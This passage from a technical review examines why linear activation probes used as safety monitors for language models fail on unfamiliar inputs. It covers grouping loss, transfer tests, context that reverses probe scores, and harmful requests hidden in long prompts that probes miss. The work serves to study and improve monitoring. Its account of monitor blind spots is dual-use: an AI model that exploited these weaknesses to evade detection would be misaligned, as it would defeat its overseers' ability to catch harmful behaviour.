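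Developers also fit a probe's projection to labels, unlike the subspaces in MoBLeS, which should make harmful merging less common on data similar to the training data. But a direction can help to predict the training labels by chance. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse probes that predict a number by least squares. They describe the activations in terms of their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The weight on each component is then

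weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of *regularization*, a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, λ is zero and a small variance in the denominator can turn a tiny accidental covariance into a large weight.

For example, with 8,000 training examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1, a component unrelated to the target typically gets a weight of about 0.011 if its standard deviation is 1, and about 1.1 if its standard deviation is 0.01. Both components add equally little to the prediction on the training data, because the low-variance component hardly varies there. But a new input one unit out along the low-variance component would shift the prediction by 1.1. With λ = 10,000, the weight on that component falls to about 0.0001.

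Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 activations per token at each layer. They fitted probes to predict people's birth years from the activations at the end of their names. To see whether the model used a probe's direction, they replaced the component along that direction in one person's activations with the component from another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's.

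The unregularized probe had a lower prediction error on the examples used to fit it (0.067) than the regularized probe (0.251). However, swapping along the unregularized probe's direction left the model's mean squared error in predicting the second person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the regularized probe's direction reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction optimized for this purpose. A monitor can read a direction that the model doesn't use as long as the direction keeps predicting the label, but there is no reason to expect this of a probe that relies on chance correlations in quiet directions.

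### How much of the representation a probe ignores

A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the probed property makes up a large part of the representation, so the probe may still ignore much of it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrate this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* by showing that a probe can also read many properties from random features.

Their argument treats the property as an average over infinitely many possible features, each with its own weight. A random sample of d features, with the same weights, gives an estimate of this average, and the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. To keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

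d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

features, where k is the number of properties, K limits the size of each feature, and R measures how complicated the properties are relative to the features. For one property with K = R = 1, 1,000 random features are enough to keep the mean squared error below 0.01 with 90% probability. No feature has to be learned. In a simulation with two underlying coordinates, a linear probe on an untrained network recovered both almost perfectly once the network had about 100 units.

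Kutluozen and colleagues therefore propose three further measurements. All three require images or other inputs with known underlying *factors*, such as the positions of objects.

*Reverse predictivity* measures how well the factors predict the activations, as the fraction of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the factors explains. Suppose that 12 of 100 activations each hold one factor and the other 88 vary by the same amount for unrelated reasons. A probe can recover every factor exactly, but the reverse predictivity is only 0.12. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare artificial networks with brains. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), for instance, predicts recorded neurons from a model's units and vice versa, then combines the two results in a score that penalizes a large gap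 between them.

*Spectral concentration* measures how well the factors account for the directions in which the activations vary most. It takes as many leading principal components as there are factors, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the fraction of each one's variance that a linear function of the factors explains.

The last measurement is *transfer*: researchers fit a probe under one condition and test it under another in which the same factors apply.

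For the transfer test, Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 simple scenes in each of two visual styles, one underwater and one a Western landscape. Each scene contained four people and two animals, and the factors were their 12 position coordinates. The main model was DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, and the baseline was the same network with random weights. In the table, R² is the fraction of variance explained, computed from the model's 768-number summary of each image. The correlations use an average over image patches.

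| Measurement | DINOv3 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| R², positions predicted from activations | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| R², activations predicted from positions | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Correlation, tested on the same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, tested on the other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The probe recovers the positions well, although the positions explain less than a fifth of the variance in the activations. The untrained network's figure of 0.33 understates what random features can do, because the fixed regularization penalty was too strong for its much smaller activations. With a tuned penalty, the figure rises to 0.66, compared with 0.91 for DINOv3.

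The figure of 0.18 should also be compared with the highest value possible. Twelve factors can explain at most the variance in 12 directions, so reverse predictivity can't exceed the share of variance in the 12 leading components. In the underwater style, this ceiling was 0.609. DINOv3 reached 35% of it (0.212), and the untrained network reached 5%. For a monitor with a single yes-or-no label, the ceiling is the leading component's share of the variance, which would be about 0.0002 if 4,096 activations varied equally in all directions. We should therefore expect a harm probe to have low reverse predictivity.

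The transfer results are more directly relevant to monitors. A correlation of 0.65 means the probe still puts positions in roughly the right order in the new style. But the predicted values were badly wrong, with an R² as low as −58.8, where always guessing the average would give zero. Kutluozen and colleagues had already centred the activations separately for each style, so a difference in average activation between styles can't explain this. When they used labelled images from the new style to rescale the probe's output, R² rose to 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other. A monitor has no such labels for a new kind of input, and its alarm threshold depends on the scale of the output.

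None of these measurements shows that a representation is good. On dSprites, a standard set of images of simple shapes, the untrained network had higher reverse predictivity than DINOv3, because the shape's position and size already account for much of the variation between images. The measurements also depend on variance, so they give little weight to a factor that the model stores in a low-variance direction. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest had more accurate probes than the smallest (0.914 compared with 0.855) but lower reverse predictivity (0.169 compared with 0.257), so more accurate probes can ignore a larger share of the representation. All the models were image models.

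### Grouping loss

Much of what a probe ignores, such as whether a request is formal or casual, may be harmless. Differences between activations with the same probe score matter only when they change the probability of the label.

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, measure this with the *grouping loss*. They start from *proper scoring rules*, which are penalties for predicted probabilities that are lowest on average when the prediction equals the true probability. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Let S be the probe's score and Y the label, which is 1 or 0. Let C be the fraction of positives among all inputs with that score, and Q the true probability for the individual input, given its full description. Then

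E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The term with S and C is the calibration loss, which is zero for a calibrated score. The term with C and Q is the grouping loss, which for the Brier score is the average variance of the true probabilities within a level set. The remaining term is the irreducible loss, the uncertainty left even when the full description is known. Kull and Flach prove that the expected penalty splits into these three parts for every strictly proper scoring rule.

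Suppose that 90% of the inputs scored 0.95 are certain to be positive, and the other 10% are coin-flips, with a probability of 0.5. The fraction of positives is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so the score is perfectly calibrated. The variance within the level set is

0.9 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.95)² = 0.0225

Suppose that after deployment, coin-flips make up 60% of the inputs with this score. The true rate falls to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70, but the score stays at 0.95.

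| | 10% coin-flips | 60% coin-flips |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| True rate | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Grouping loss | 0.0225 | 0.0600 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.0250 | 0.1500 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.2725 |

The calibration loss in the right-hand column comes entirely from the change in the mixture, since neither type of input has changed. A calibration test before deployment would not have predicted this loss, but the grouping loss could already have been measured then. If the grouping loss had been zero, the change in the mixture would not have affected calibration.

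Recalibration, which maps each score to a new one, can change 0.95 to 0.70 and remove the calibration loss. It can't remove the grouping loss, because inputs that shared the old score also share the new one. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) makes this point for all proper scoring rules, and shows that for the logarithmic scoring rule, the grouping loss equals the information that the full description adds about the label once the score is known. In the example with 10% coin-flips, the label's uncertainty is 0.29 bits given the score and 0.10 bits given the full description, so the grouping loss is 0.19 bits.

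Grouping loss is therefore zero exactly when the score meets the sufficiency condition, as Tasche (2021) proves in *Calibrating sufficiently*. A score meets this condition if it ranks all inputs in the same order as their true probabilities, with ties only where those probabilities are equal. Tasche notes that practitioners often assume such a ranking, but considers the assumption much less plausible when the true probability depends on all the available information.

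A linear probe's score is sufficient only if the probability of harm is constant across each 4,095-dimensional sheet. This holds in the textbook case where the activations of harmful and harmless inputs follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with different centres but matching spreads in every direction. If the spreads differ, the best prediction generally depends on squares and products of activations, which no single weighted sum can capture.

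The split between grouping loss and irreducible uncertainty depends on the chosen full space. Chrisman's robot has no grouping loss relative to its own sensors, so all its uncertainty about the charger counts as irreducible. For a probe at one layer, uncertainty due to information that the layer's activations have lost also counts as irreducible.

### The cost of grouping loss for decisions

As with A and B, the harm done by merging depends on the alarm threshold. If a miss and a false alarm each have a loss of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. In the example with 10% coin-flips, raising an alarm is then at least as good as not raising one for every input in the level set, so the grouping adds no loss. Now suppose a false alarm has a loss of 0.9 and a miss has a loss of 0.1, perhaps because an alarm suspends a customer's account. The threshold is then 0.9, and the monitor still flags every input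 scored 0.95, including the coin-flips, which it should not flag. Flagging a coin-flip gives an average loss of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for not flagging it. Since coin-flips make up 10% of the level set, the grouping adds an average loss of 0.04 per input.

A developer can't usually calculate this cost, because it depends on the full distribution of true probabilities. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove limits that require only the variance V within the level set, the true rate c and the threshold t. If the two costs add up to 1 and c is at least t, the extra cost per input after recalibration is at least

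V − (1 − c)(c − t)

or zero if this is negative, and at most

½ (√(V + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

At a threshold of 0.9, the limits are 0.02 and 0.054, and the true value is 0.04. At a threshold of 0.5, the limits are 0 and 0.012. Grouping loss matters most when the true rate is close to the threshold, because the true probabilities are then more likely to lie on both sides of it.

### Estimating grouping loss from labelled data

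The true probability Q is unknown for every individual input, so nobody can compute the variance directly. It is possible, though, to compare groups of inputs. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, developed the first estimator of this kind for standard data with one label per input. It has four steps:

1. Sort the labelled inputs into bins by score, for example 15 bins.
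2. Within each bin, use half of the inputs to fit a decision tree, which divides the full space into regions where the labels differ as much as possible.
3. With the other half, compute the fraction of positives in each region and the variance of these fractions.
4. Subtract the variance that would arise from small samples and from the width of the bin.

The method needs separate halves because a tree can always find regions that differ by chance in the data used to fit it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues build the regions from the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. For a probe, the natural choice would be the layer it reads.

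Suppose a bin contains n inputs in the second half of the data, of which a fraction c are positive, and region j contains nⱼ inputs, of which a fraction μⱼ are positive. The estimate before correcting for the width of the bin is

Σⱼ (nⱼ/n)(μⱼ − c)² − [Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) μⱼ(1 − μⱼ)/(nⱼ − 1) − c(1 − c)/(n − 1)]

The square bracket is the correction for small samples. If a tree perfectly separates 900 inputs that are certain to be positive from 100 that each have a probability of 0.5, and 50 of those 100 turn out positive, the sum before the bracket is 0.0225 and the correction is only 0.0002. The correction is essential when regions are small. If every input in a large bin had a probability of 0.5, the variance between regions of 12 inputs would be about 0.021 by chance alone, almost as large as the real effect in the example.

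Binning can also make grouping loss appear where there is none, because a bin mixes inputs with different scores. If a calibrated probe has no grouping loss and its scores are spread evenly over a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the true probabilities in the bin still have a variance of 0.021. For a bin from 0.9 to 1, the variance is 0.0008. The method therefore fits a smooth curve for the true rate at each score and subtracts the curve's variance within each bin.

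Even with unlimited data, the estimate is only a lower bound, because each region may still mix inputs with different probabilities. Suppose the tree finds two equal regions, one with 4% coin-flips and the other with 16%. Their rates are 0.98 and 0.92, and the variance between them is 0.0009, or 4% of the true value. The estimate misses the other 96%, which is variance within the regions. More and better-chosen regions can recover more of it, but each one needs enough labels. In a simulation with a known grouping loss, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that the estimate came close to the true value when the regions were fine enough. They suggest aiming for about a dozen inputs per region.

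A high estimate is therefore evidence that the score merges inputs it shouldn't, but a low estimate may only mean that the tree used the wrong regions. The fraction of positives, c, gives a crude upper limit on the grouping loss, because the grouping and irreducible losses add up to c(1 − c), which is 0.0475 in the example. To separate the two losses, a developer would need several independent labels for the same input, which exist only in special cases.

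### Early measurements of grouping loss

The 2022 paper was also the first to measure grouping loss in pretrained networks. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not reduce it. After recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt, was calibrated on average but strongly overconfident in one part of the activation space and underconfident in another. Images in different regions seemed to differ in realism and type of rendition.

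A language model showed the same pattern. The researchers used a version of BART fine-tuned to judge whether a question belonged to a named topic, with five of the ten topics in its training data. They found grouping loss on the five topics that were not in the training data, but no evidence of it on the five that were.

These results are consistent with the expectation that fitting a model preserves the distinctions that mattered in training and loses others. A failure to detect grouping loss on familiar data is weaker evidence, because the estimate is a lower bound. The networks also predate current language models, and the scores were the networks' confidence in their own answers, not the output of a separate harm probe. The comparison with a linear probe is still close, because the final layer of such a classifier is also linear. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective*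 (2024) later extended the approach to the confidence scores of generative language models.

### Recalibrating within regions

Once a developer has found regions with different rates, it is natural to use them to correct the score. The 2025 paper by Perez-Lebel and colleagues proposes this as Grouping Loss Adaptive Recalibration, or GLAR. It replaces the score of an input x with

P(Y = 1 | same score as x, same region as x)

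In the example, if the regions separate the two types perfectly, GLAR would change the score of inputs certain to be positive from 0.95 to 1 and the score of coin-flips to 0.5. Both new scores would remain correct when coin-flips rise from 10% to 60%. If each region's rate were exact, decisions based on GLAR could be no worse than those based on ordinary recalibration. In practice, each rate is estimated from a limited number of labels, so using too many regions would replace grouping error with sampling error.

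Tests of GLAR and eight other corrections on hate-speech detection covered six pretrained language models, 14 datasets and 11 alarm thresholds. The first test was whether the estimated losses from miscalibration and grouping could predict which models were worth correcting. Together, these estimates explained 83% of the variation in how much fine-tuning improved decisions, while common measures such as the Brier score and AUROC explained at most 20%. The estimated grouping loss alone explained about half of the variation in improvement beyond ordinary recalibration, and the common measures explained at most a tenth.

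More elaborate forms of recalibration did no better than isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from old scores to new ones. Fine-tuning improved decisions more than recalibration did, and so did training a second model on the activations and the original score together. One version of the second model took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. GLAR needed less computation than fine-tuning or the second model but improved decisions less.

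Fine-tuning in this study changed only the last layer, which is much like refitting a linear probe. Its success suggests that some of the grouping loss came from choosing a poor direction rather than from using a single direction. Refitting is then the simpler remedy if the developer has labels for the new kind of input.

GLAR needs such labels too, and it has to read the activations as well as the score whenever the monitor runs. A decision tree assigns every list of activations to some region, however far that list is from the labelled examples, so a new kind of input would receive the rate of whichever region it fell into.

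## Testing a monitor on inputs unlike its training data

A probe scores any list of activations, including one unlike anything in its training data. A developer can check those scores by labeling some inputs of a new kind and comparing the probe's scores with the labels. Developers often find confident errors this way. But an error alone doesn't show that the probe merged inputs it should have kept apart, because probes can also fail on new inputs for other reasons.

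In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on part of a language model rather than on a monitor. They trained small models on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this with *attention*, which compares lists of numbers called embeddings to decide which earlier tokens to use. Friedman and colleagues projected these embeddings onto their few most important directions, computed from 1,000 training strings.

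The simplified model, which kept only four directions of the embeddings, made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On strings with unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The projection had therefore dropped information that the model needed and that the full embeddings contained. Friedman and colleagues' analysis suggests that the projection kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. Depths 5 and 7 would then look alike, although different brackets may be open at each. This comes close to showing aliasing, but the rest of the model was built for the full embeddings and might have failed on simplified ones even if the projection had kept every depth distinct.

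Another simplified version of the model, which could use only the token with the highest attention, did slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings, where the original was right about 75% of the time. This simplification required no fitting to data, whereas the four directions came from the training strings and reflected what varied most among them.

Larger models trained on Java code showed a similar gap when Friedman and colleagues tested them on other programming languages. The worst case was an attention head that helps the model repeat words from earlier in a function. Reducing its embeddings from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement with the original on these repeated words to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for an unfamiliar language.

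### Three causes of confident errors

Suppose the earlier probe, which has weights (2, 1) on two activations and a bias of −3, was trained on inputs whose weighted sums, including the bias, were between −3 and 3. These sums correspond to scores between 0.05 and 0.95.

The probe gives the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3) the same score, 0.88. Suppose 98% of inputs like (2, 1) are harmful and 48% of inputs like (1, 3) are. As with the earlier coin flips, the score can be calibrated on the training data but become too high once inputs like (1, 3) are more common. This failure, a *changed mix*, is the one that aliasing causes. The developer could have measured the grouping loss beforehand, unless the training data contained no inputs like (1, 3).

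For the input (5, 4), the sum is 11 and the probe's score is 0.99998, although no training input had a sum above 3. This *extreme score* depends on the assumption that the trend in the training data continues far beyond it. The probe can be wrong here even if it hasn't merged this input with another one. A developer can catch such cases without the full space by comparing the sum with its range in training.

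A *changed link* means the same activations now have a different label. If the developer adopts a narrower definition of harm, the share of inputs like (2, 1) labeled harmful might fall from 98% to 30%. A monitor that reads every activation would make the same mistake, and only new labels can reveal it.

Whether a failure counts as a changed mix or a changed link can depend on the choice of full space. Suppose sarcasm reverses what a phrase implies. If the chosen activations don't encode sarcasm, sarcastic and sincere inputs can have identical activations but different labels, so the link has changed. If another layer does encode it, adding that layer to the full space makes the same failure a changed mix. The monitor still merges sarcastic and sincere inputs, but a check on the full space could detect the difference. Adding layers doesn't help when the definition of harm changes, because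 no layer of the model encodes the new definition.

### The refit test

When a probe fails on new inputs, the activations may still contain the answer. To check, a developer can fit a second probe of the same kind, at the same layer, to half of the labelled new inputs and test it on the other half. If the second probe is accurate, the first probe's projection lost information that the activations contain. If the second probe is also inaccurate, either the layer lacks the information or a linear probe can't extract it from the examples available.

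*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a result from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four language models. On one of the benchmark's seven datasets, which uses questions about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies. The activations therefore contained information that distinguished the lies from the honest answers, but the probes trained on other data missed it.

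A successful refit does not prove aliasing, however, because a new probe can also correct the scale of extreme scores, learn a changed link, or pick up a cue that exists only in the new dataset. A useful check before refitting is whether the old probe still ranks the new inputs well. If it does, as DINOv3's probes partly did in a new visual style, some of the error comes from the scale or the threshold.

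The developer can narrow down why a probe fails on new inputs by fitting one probe to the old and new inputs together. If this joint probe does well on both, a single direction works for both, and the first probe picked a different one that fitted the old data equally well. For example, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier findings that truth probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negated. A probe can't learn to handle negations from a training set that has none. If separate probes work on each dataset but the joint one doesn't, no single direction works for both, so the developer needs either a nonlinear probe or some way to tell the two kinds of input apart.

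*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that language models have some directions that indicate truth in only one domain and others that indicate it across domains. This would explain why some studies find that truth probes transfer widely and others find that they fail badly. The failure of one direction is therefore weak evidence about what the activations contain. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly argues that deleting a probe's direction from the activations does not remove the information the probe used, so researchers should fit a new probe before concluding that the information is gone.

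Direct proof of aliasing would require finding inputs that the old probe scores alike but that have different labels, and showing that other activations predict this difference in both the old and new data. Most tests of probes on new inputs either stop after refitting the probe or never refit it.

### Context that reverses a probe's scores

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found probes whose scores reverse during a conversation. They gave Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model yes/no questions followed by each possible answer, and fitted a linear probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The probe now scored non-factual answers higher than factual ones, even on basic science questions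 that were not in the probe's training data.

Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, which amounts to a joint refit, and obtained a probe that was robust to the instruction. So the activations still distinguished fact from falsehood, and the first probe had probably learned which answer the model was expected to give, which in ordinary conversation is the factual one. The setting is artificial, but this experiment comes closest of all these to showing aliasing, because the first probe gave high scores to both factual and non-factual answers, depending on the context, and another direction in the same activations separated them.

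The more robust probe failed as well. The researchers replayed a published conversation about whether a model is conscious, and another in which a model discusses chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. As each conversation went on, the probe began to score factual answers about the conversation's topic lower than non-factual ones. Its scores for general science questions hardly changed, so a developer who tested the probe only on those would have missed the problem.

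The reversal also happened when Gemma itself took part in the conversation instead of receiving a script. It was much weaker when the context was a science-fiction story presented as fiction. These results fit aliasing and a changed link equally well. Refitting on the topic questions, in the context of the conversation, would show whether the activations still contained the right answers.

### New subjects and new tasks

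In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (April 2026), Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes to estimate whether a model's answer is correct. They measured how the probes' performance changes as the training data become less like the test data. Each probe had 1,800 training examples. The score in the table measures how well a probe's uncertainty identifies the worst answers. A score of 1 is a perfect ordering, 0 is chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. The results are averages over three sets of short-answer questions for Llama-3.1-8B.

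| Training data | Probe on middle layer | Probe on last layer | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, various tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The last column uses the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, which requires no training data. The middle-layer probe beat this measure only when the training and test data came from the same dataset. On long answers, the same probe scored 0.32 on data from its training dataset and at most 0.12 on other datasets, and the model's own confidence was no better than chance.

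These probes are small nonlinear networks, but Stacey and colleagues also made separate linear fits, each restricted to two directions. On PubmedQA, a set of medical research questions with long answers, a fit to summarization data had a rank correlation of −0.09 with answer correctness, compared with 0.35 for a fit to PubmedQA's own training examples. On TriviaQA, the corresponding correlations were 0.27 and 0.54. The activations therefore still contained information about correctness, and the researchers conclude that the relationship between the two seems to change between datasets.

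This is consistent with aliasing but does not show it. A new task also changes the subject and the length and difficulty of the answers, any of which could alter the link between activations and correctness. Another of their experiments isolates a change in that link by keeping the test inputs and activations the same and changing only the definition of a correct answer. They trained a probe on PubmedQA using correctness ratings from GPT-5 and tested it on more questions from the same dataset. It scored 0.69 against GPT-5's ratings but −0.08 against AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer is consistent with a reference.

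Using four times as many training examples of the same kind raised the middle-layer probe's score after training on a different task only from 0.30 to 0.32, on a smaller selection of test sets. For linear probes, the fitting method mattered more. Averaged over two models, a linear probe trained on a different task scored 0.26 when fitted by many small adjustments and 0.05 when fitted by exact least squares. Both had the same activations available, so some of the loss came from the choice of direction, possibly because exact fits rely on the quiet directions that Emneby and colleagues identified.

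### From short prompts to long ones

A change in prompt length alone can make a probe fail. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each probe missed and the share of long harmless prompts that it flagged.

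| Probe | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window counts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The linear probe fails because it averages over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose the weighted sum is 5 for each of the 1,000 tokens in a harmful request and −5 for each of the other 899,000 tokens. The average is −4.99, compared with −5 if the request were absent. Ordinary differences between code repositories would easily hide a difference of 0.01, so the probe effectively can't distinguish harmful long prompts from harmless ones.

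The attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but it also missed most of the long harmful requests. Adding long prompts to its training data solved the problem, which shows that the information was in the activations. This refit cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The activations for all the long prompts do not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out of it. The probe in the last row was trained only on short prompts. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest result, so a short harmful passage still stands out.

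This is strong evidence of aliasing, because a different projection of the same activations recovered most of the missed requests without any new training data. It is not proof, because a miss also depends on the threshold. If the scores of all long prompts fell by a similar amount, a lower threshold could recover some of the requests.

Taking the highest score can cause the opposite error. Suppose one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold by chance. A 1,000-token prompt then has about a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has about a 59% chance. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes, which added up the highest values from 20 readings of the tokens, flagged 82% of long harmless prompts and only 1% of short ones, as expected if longer prompts have more chances to produce an extreme value.

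### A probe that recognizes the template

In *Confidence Without Cause* (November 2026), Mishra, Sharma and Kumar examined a probe's individual mistakes. They wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the area of the laboratory floor. A computer algebra system checked that the detail could not affect the answer. They called a family sensitive if changing the detail lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's probability for the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. Of the 140 families in the main analysis, 70 were sensitive.

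A linear probe on the model's activations from before it answered predicted which families were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. It made some errors with very high confidence. It gave a score of 0.966 to an Ohm's law problem where the irrelevant detail had no effect, and 0.998 to a momentum problem where the effect was well below the cut-off.

Both problems follow the template of sensitive ones, but neither contains an irrelevant number close to the correct answer. Such numbers caused the largest effects. In one problem, an irrelevant torque of 6.9 newton-metres reduced the probability of the correct answer, 6.928, by a factor of more than 20,000. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probe detects the template well but numerical closeness poorly.

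These errors look like aliasing, because problems with the same template get high scores whether or not they contain a near-match. But nobody has shown that the activations encode closeness in a form that another probe could detect, so the information may be missing from the activations rather than discarded by the monitor. Closeness is also only part of the explanation, since its correlation with the size of the effect was 0.07 across 100 families.

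The probe also failed to transfer between types of irrelevant detail. A probe trained on details with different units from the answer had an AUROC of 0.451 when tested on details with the same units. Training on same-unit details and testing on different-unit details gave 0.511, and both results are close to chance. A probe trained and tested on same-unit details reached 0.728, although at a different layer, which suggests that the activations contained the information but the direction learned from different-unit details missed it. This is consistent with aliasing, but the transfer figures are imprecise because only 35 families had details with different units.

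Pooling different types of problem can make a probe look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues tested another probe, without refitting it, on 15 families of problems written after it was trained. Its AUROC was 0.820 across all 15 families, but 0.667 within the five that included details with the same units as the answer and 0.688 within the ten that restated a quantity in equivalent units.

The gap comes from comparisons between the ten equivalent-unit families and the other five. The 15 families form 50 pairs of one sensitive and one stable family. The reported figures imply that the probe correctly ordered 26 of the 28 pairs that span the two groups, but only 15 of the 22 pairs within a group. The probe tended to score the equivalent-unit families higher, and eight of them were sensitive, compared with two of the other five. With a different mix of families, the same scores could give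 a much lower AUROC.

### Probes that transfer well

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* is the main evidence that monitors can work on inputs unlike their training data. Its probes were trained on conversations written by GPT-4o and still had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on outside datasets, which included medical notes, mental-health conversations and requests in several languages. To discourage shortcuts, the researchers varied the tone, length, language and style of the training messages, and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could easily label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

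The probe could not have reached this AUROC if it had often given high-stakes and low-stakes conversations the same scores, so harmful merging must have been limited on these datasets. But a probe with a high AUROC can still be confidently wrong on a small group of conversations. If it gave 5% of high-stakes conversations the lowest scores of all and ranked everything else perfectly, its AUROC would still be 0.95.

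The test sets were also easier than real traffic in some respects. The researchers removed ambiguous conversations and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes ones. With a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If one in 100 conversations were high-stakes, only about 30% of the probe's alarms would be correct at that threshold.

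The probe made some confident mistakes on hand-written examples. It classified a question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but its classification changed when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". This is consistent with aliasing between real emergencies and incidental uses of the word, although a single example can't show how common the problem is.

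Further training on as few as 32 labelled conversations from the new datasets improved the probe, and training on more of them made it better than the best language-model monitor given only instructions. The activations therefore contained useful information that the original probe had not used. The improvement is consistent with aliasing, but it would also be expected if the datasets differed slightly in what counts as high-stakes.

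*Legible Failures* (2026) reports another success, with probes that detect when a model mixes up which facts in a prompt belong together. The study changed one aspect of the prompts at a time: the names and obligations, the distracting text (both replaced with unfamiliar ones), or the amount of interfering material. Without refitting, the probes beat the model's own confidence on all six models under each change, by 0.100 on average. Stacey and colleagues used a similar baseline, and their middle-layer probe lost to it on short answers whenever the training data came from a different source. Many of their tests changed the task, the subject and the length of the answers together, whereas *Legible Failures* kept the task the same. Neither success is evidence for aliasing, and both suggest that a fixed direction can still work after moderate changes.

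### Predicting transfer by comparing probes

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely a probe's weights align with those of a probe trained on the new data, is a poor guide to how well the first probe will transfer. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it treats all activations alike even if some hardly vary. Angles can also mislead when developers replace the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probe's AUROC on the same prompts changed by less than 0.03.

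Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, published in June 2026, instead weight the comparison by how much the activations vary in the new data:

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

Here u is the old probe's weight vector, v is the weight vector of a probe fitted to the new data, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the new activations, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' weighted sums on the new inputs.

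Suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) on them. The second activation hardly varies, so both probes rank inputs mostly by the first and nearly agree. Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity reflects this, at (100 − 1) / (100 + 1), or 0.98. Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 100) / 101, or −0.98, which makes them seem nearly opposite.

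Ying and colleagues tested the measure on three language models and 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. In every condition, a linear fit on the similarity explained more than 93% of the variation in the old probe's AUROC on new data. With ordinary cosine similarity, the figure fell as low as 6%.

The relationship between the old probe's AUROC and its similarity to the new probe is nearly a straight line because both flatten as the old probe separates the classes better. Let s be the distance between the average sums of the positive and negative inputs along the old probe's direction, divided by the typical spread within each class. If the two classes are equally common and their sums are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new probe also separates the classes very well, the similarity is close to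 s/√(4 + s²). For s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the similarity is 0.45. For s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71.

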